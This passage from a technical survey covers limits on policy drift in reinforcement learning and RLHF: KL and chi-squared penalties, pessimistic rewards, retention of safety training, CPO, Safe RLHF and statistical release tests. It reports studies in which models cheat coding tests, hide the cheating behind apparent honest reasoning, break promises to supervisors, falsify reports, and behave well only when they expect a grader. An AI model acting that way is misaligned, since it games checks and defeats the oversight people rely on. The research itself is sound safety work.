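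This divergence restrains rare behaviour much better than KL, because it averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The quantiliser that samples from the top 37% gives a common scale, since it has a KL divergence of 1 nat, a chi-squared divergence of 1.72 and a largest ratio of 2.72. Limits at these values have very different effects on a one-in-a-million behaviour:

| Limit | Highest frequency it allows |
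|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.72 | 0.13% |
| Ratio of 2.72 for every response | 0.00027% |

The other change is to compare the states visited instead of the choices made in each state. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy saved money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its choices stayed close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on choices fails to guarantee the true reward in such settings. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

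The experiments compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds (higher is better). In the RLHF column, the chi-squared penalty applies to responses, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
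| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training was disastrous on every task, which is good evidence that some limit on drift helps. Comparing visited states made a large difference on the insulin and gridworld tasks. The evidence for choosing chi-squared over KL is weaker. In RLHF, the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between the KL runs, and on the pandemic task a KL penalty on visited states did best, at −10.24.

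These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, and choosing that strength requires the true reward, which a developer does not have. The researchers found, though, that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. Chi-squared penalties on visited states are also harder to apply, because no formula gives the frequencies of states. The method instead trains a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimates the ratio of state frequencies from its output.

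### When the reference is only a prediction

All these limits assume that the reference policy is acceptable. A language model's reference policy is usually a prediction of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy close to such a prediction is not necessarily close to what people would actually write.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which is part of the problem. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because it has too little data to rule the action out. The KL divergence of the imitator from the people is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

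The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis about the people, and any event that has never happened before. A second hypothesis predicts the same behaviour until the event and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards.
2. The program for the second hypothesis is longer by a fixed number of bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions.
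3. All the data come from before the event, so they cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. The imitator must keep giving the second one some weight, which halves with each extra bit.
4. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can wait for the event and then follow the second hypothesis. It pays once for the switch, about 0.7 nats per extra bit, and almost nothing afterwards.

More training data hardly helps, because it increases the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting TV instead of KL would be worse, because the policy would then raise the probability only of actions that maximise the flawed reward, even with a perfect reference.

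The experiment used PPO to train an agent based on the open model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation. An unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a strict total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a drift limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of this limit on its first few silences. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no drift. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

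Always doing something that happens once in 22,000 conversations uses 10 nats of the KL budget. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. Silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the average KL per token was lower. Total KL is therefore more informative than the per-token average.

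The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch a language model into a simple, unwanted pattern with little drift from the base model. The researchers acknowledge that it does not test the full theorem. Silence was simple in itself, not because it maximised the reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

The size of the theorem's fixed amount of drift also matters, because even a compact program that searches for the best actions would probably take hundreds of bits, and following it would use hundreds of nats. A limit of 10 nats over an agent's whole lifetime would prevent that, but a limit of 1 nat per response would not if the agent could save up its unused allowance over thousands of responses.

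They propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every hypothesis that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the choice to a person. With high probability, it never gives an action a higher probability than the real people would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested one.

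### Making the reward more cautious

Pessimism is easier to apply to the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a KL penalty is a crude way to express uncertainty, because it is too lenient towards some nearby policies and too strict towards some distant ones. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it in repeated rounds:

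1. A fixed policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the current reward model picks the one with the highest score.
2. An update lowers the scores of these winners relative to the scores of typical responses.
3. The same update also penalises the reward model for mispredicting the human comparisons in its training data.

This process lowers high scores unless the data support them, in which case lowering them would make the predictions worse. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ sampling with the resulting model does about as well as with any other reward model, as long as the dataset covers the responses that the other model would select.

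On the Reddit summarisation task, PET raised the win rate of best-of-$n$ sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO with the pessimistic reward and no KL penalty also produced a good policy, even though it ended far from the policy that generated the data. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. But the tests covered only summaries and film reviews, and the proof does not cover responses unlike any in the dataset, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

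Another option is to correct the proxy with new human judgements. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy, ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards the proxy had set too high. They then repeat the process with the corrected reward. The reference policy doesn't need to be good, because it is used for comparison and doesn't limit how far the trained policy can drift.

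They tested this on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and gridworld tasks. The repaired reward led to better policies than the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and the method still worked well when the reference policy was random. However, they simulated the comparisons using the true reward, and real people may not notice harm in the behaviour they compare. In the insulin task, performance also eventually deteriorated when they trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair.

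## Update limits, retained safety behaviour and direct constraints on harm

A better reward only improves the behaviour it measures. A model trained on mathematics should also keep its other abilities and continue to refuse dangerous requests, but the mathematics reward measures neither. Several studies have tested whether limiting policy drift protects this unmeasured behaviour, since a model that has hardly changed should have kept most of it.

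### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no reference penalty. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and programming.

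Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and hardly changed the old scores. Supervised fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the new task but substantially lowered scores on the old ones, most of all in mathematics. Across the language-model runs, a quadratic function of the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

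Shenfeld and colleagues then built a small test that they could run many times. A simple network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier.

| Measure of change | Variance in forgetting explained |
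|---|---|
| KL, starting model first | 96% |
| KL, trained model first | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

These results support TRPO's choice to measure changes in output probabilities instead of parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than the correlations. They calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy at the smallest possible KL divergence, then trained the network on them with supervised learning. This network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised learning does not in itself cause heavy forgetting.

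Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose the network sees a 4, any even digit counts as correct, and the network gives even digits a total probability of 50%, including 1% for "8". Doubling the probability of every even digit makes the answer always correct, and the KL divergence, with the trained model as the first argument, is 0.69 nats. Supervised training on labels that call every even image an "8" also produces correct answers, but the divergence is 4.6 nats. They prove that, under suitable conditions and with rewards of 0 and 1, the policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

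The theorem does not fully explain the fit, because the best predictor is the divergence with the starting model as its first argument. Computed in that order, the divergence is infinite for both policies in the example, since neither ever answers with an odd digit.

### Retention without clipping or a penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they doubt that KL divergence is the reason. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average loss on other tasks, which included two safety datasets. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points, were:

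| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Most of this retention did not come from the usual limits on policy change. Removing the reference penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction-following. Clipping had no effect because Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after sampling each batch.

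They credit on-policy data instead. Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented it. The data therefore had to be updated as the policy changed, though not at every step. In a simulation with bell curves, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

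Across their runs on the two smallest models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Some pairs of runs even went the wrong way:

| Model and training task | Method | KL from start (nats) | Loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Supervised, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Supervised, a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
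| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The GRPO run drifted over 20 times as far as the Qwen run but showed no loss. The two runs used different models and tasks, and longer answers may account for some of the gap, but the two general-knowledge runs with Llama share both model and task. KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised training fairly well, but it poorly predicts how much a particular run has forgotten. The loss is an average over several tasks, so a small loss does not show that the model retained its safety behaviour.

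### Safety scores during later fine-tuning

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems with a range of learning rates and training lengths. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models lost less. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of about 0.3 nats per token, which would be 60 nats for a 200-token answer.

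This correlation doesn't establish that drift itself weakens safety, since a higher learning rate increases drift and could also damage safety in other ways. But the result shows that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

Their remedy, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), changes the original safety training so that later drift does less damage. Instead of the policy's own average reward, it maximises the lowest average reward of any policy within a given KL distance. This worst case has a closed form, and the objective becomes

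$$\max_{\pi}\; -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]\Big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to low-reward responses, and a very large one gives nearly the ordinary average reward. Suppose one policy gets a reward of 0.8 on every response, while another gets 1 on 90% of responses and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with $\lambda$ = 0.2 the first term of the objective is 0.8 for the first policy and 0.45 for the second. The second policy's value is lower because a shift of about 2 nats could raise its share of zero-reward responses from 10% to 94%.

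Models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety behaviour than GRPO models after fine-tuning on mathematics or general instructions. Mistral learned the mathematics about equally well in both cases, reaching 56.2% on the problems after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO, so the safety difference was not simply a result of learning less. FRPO also preserved more mathematical skill when Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics model on programming. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after GRPO but only to 64.5% after FRPO, with almost identical programming scores.

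The theory is less convincing as a way of choosing $\lambda$. It sets $\lambda$ to the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the KL budget for a whole response. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead used per-token budgets of 0.02 to 0.3 nats, which gave $\lambda$ between 0.09 and 0.35. With the same drift per token, a 200-token response would give $\lambda$ of about 0.025 or less. The choice of 0.2 therefore depends on the experiments.

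Across 48 fine-tuning settings, FRPO models generally had higher safety scores than GRPO models at similar KL divergences. How much safety a model loses for a given amount of drift thus depends on its earlier training.

### Small changes on the training prompts

Training software usually measures KL divergence on the training prompts, where the policy can change much less than it does on other prompts. Suppose a model chooses between complying and refusing, and one shared parameter raises the logit for complying on every prompt. On mathematics prompts, this logit is 6 higher than the one for refusing, so the model complies 99.75% of the time. On harmful prompts, it is 2 lower, so the model complies 12% of the time.

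If training on mathematics raises the shared parameter by 3, the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats on mathematics prompts but 1.0 nats on harmful prompts, where the compliance rate rises to 73%. Measuring KL on a fixed set of harmful prompts would detect the change, but one could also use that set to count refusals directly.

Drift from the original model can also improve safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose Mistral partly because it had no built-in safeguards, so a policy that stayed very close to it would have kept answering harmful requests. They also found that weakening the reference penalty during FRPO training, which allowed more drift, helped safety behaviour survive later fine-tuning.

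### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code through supervised fine-tuning also gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning, in which models learned to cheat in its own coding environments and then behaved badly on unrelated tests.

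Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested KL penalties in a replication at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests they could cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests could fail. In one set of runs, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. The KL penalty against the reference model had a coefficient of 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

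All four models learned to cheat under most of these settings, so the penalties did not reliably prevent cheating. In a wider set of runs, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to cheat faster when the penalty was weaker.

The effect on broader misalignment is less clear. The 32-billion-parameter model showed more misalignment without a penalty than with one, but the 7-billion-parameter model's average misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with the strongest one. Each comparison used very few runs, and many models that cheated did not become broadly misaligned.

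The penalty also seemed to make cheating harder to detect. With a coefficient of 0.02, the models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then submitted a cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes this as a new result that Anthropic's study did not report. The penalty may have this effect because a cheat needs only a few tokens of code, while openly planning one changes much more of the text and so incurs a larger penalty. Golechha and colleagues regard the link to the penalty as tentative because they did not repeat the comparison with more random seeds.

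What a model learns may matter more than how long it trains. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment scores rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where models never learned to cheat. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, models that cheated scored about the same as models that never did. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an exception, a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar environments, without becoming broadly misaligned.

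### Reward-seeking over one training run

A model can also do what its developers want for the wrong reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores its output) rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can give identical answers. The KL divergence between them on the training prompts can then be zero, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

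To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of their graders' preferences.

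They applied this to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
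| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The increase was therefore not just a general rise in sensitivity to the invented documents.

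This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, but it comes from a single run of one model family. The main text compares checkpoints by training progress and reports no KL divergence or other measure of policy drift. The study therefore can't show whether tighter limits on policy change would have slowed the growth.

### A limit on expected cost

Harm can also have its own score and its own limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues developed alongside their bound for the average divergence, gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The policy's total expected cost $J_C$ must stay below a limit $d$. Each update solves

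$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_{\text{old}})+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}\le\delta$$

where $A_C$ is the cost advantage, calculated like the ordinary advantage but from costs. The expectations use states from the old policy's data and actions from the new policy. The trust region keeps the new policy close enough for this cost estimate to be useful. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no permitted update can satisfy it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.

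The new policy can still exceed the limit, because it visits different states. The worst case is

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1, the discount is 0.99, the KL limit is 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1. The bound allows the policy to exceed the limit by 140, although the total discounted cost can never be more than 100. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a KL limit of about 0.0000005. As with the reward bound, the formal guarantee is empty at practical settings.

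CPO worked much better than its bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every environment. In most runs, they allowed for approximation errors by adding a safety margin to the cost, based on the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

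Fixed penalties were much harder to set. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very large violations of the cost limit, while a penalty of 5 stopped the robot from earning any reward. A primal-dual method, which raises the penalty when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout.

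CPO needs a cost for every step, an estimate of the current policy's total cost and a network that predicts future cost. It protects only against harms that the cost function includes. It also limits only the average cost, so an expected cost of 1 per episode can mean a cost of 1 in every episode or a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000.

### A separate cost model

Nobody can write down a cost function that covers everything harmful a chatbot might say, so Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, learns one from human judgements. Labellers' judgements of helpfulness train a reward model, and their separate judgements of harmlessness train a cost model.

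Comparisons alone can't provide a limit, because they determine only the gaps between scores. Labellers therefore also say whether each response is harmful at all. The cost model learns to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so zero is a meaningful boundary. Training then maximises the average reward subject to an average cost of at most zero:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]$$

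The penalty $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above zero and falls when the cost is below zero. This is a primal-dual method, so the policy can exceed the limit during training, as the robots did.

The average cost can also hide harmful responses. If 95% of responses have a cost of −1 and 5% are seriously harmful, with a cost of 10, the average is −0.45 and the policy satisfies the constraint. The cost model is also a proxy, so a policy can learn to write harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, just as it can exploit a reward model. Safe RLHF therefore needs reliable harm labels for responses like those the current policy writes, and new labels as the policy changes.

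### Testing an update before accepting it

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, tests a new policy before adopting it but does not limit the size of the update. It uses one part of the available data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. The candidate replaces the old policy only if this bound is above a required level, such as the old policy's performance. The test data must be separate because estimates from the data used to choose a candidate tend to overstate its performance.

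A simple version of the test shows how much data this takes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the test uses $n$ independent responses from the candidate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of

$$\text{average reward}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of error. With 1,000 responses and an error probability of 5%, the average has to beat the required level by 0.039. Reducing this margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 responses. If a run tests 1,000 updates and the probability of even one wrong acceptance must stay below 5%, each test needs about 50,000. Statistical tests are therefore more practical for choosing a model to release than for checking every gradient step.

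The original method uses importance sampling to estimate an untested policy's performance from the old policy's data, without running the new policy. This is valuable for a medical treatment or a robot, but large importance weights make the estimate much noisier. If weights can be as large as 10, the simple bound requires 100 times as much data. With a language model, a developer can avoid the weights by sampling the new policy's responses in a closed test environment.

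The same approach can test for harm instead of reward. If 30,000 independent responses contain no harmful ones, the harm rate is below one in 10,000 with about 95% confidence. This holds however far the policy has moved, but it requires a judge who recognises the harm and test prompts that resemble real use. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. A reward-seeking model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check its answers could pass and still behave differently when it expects no check.
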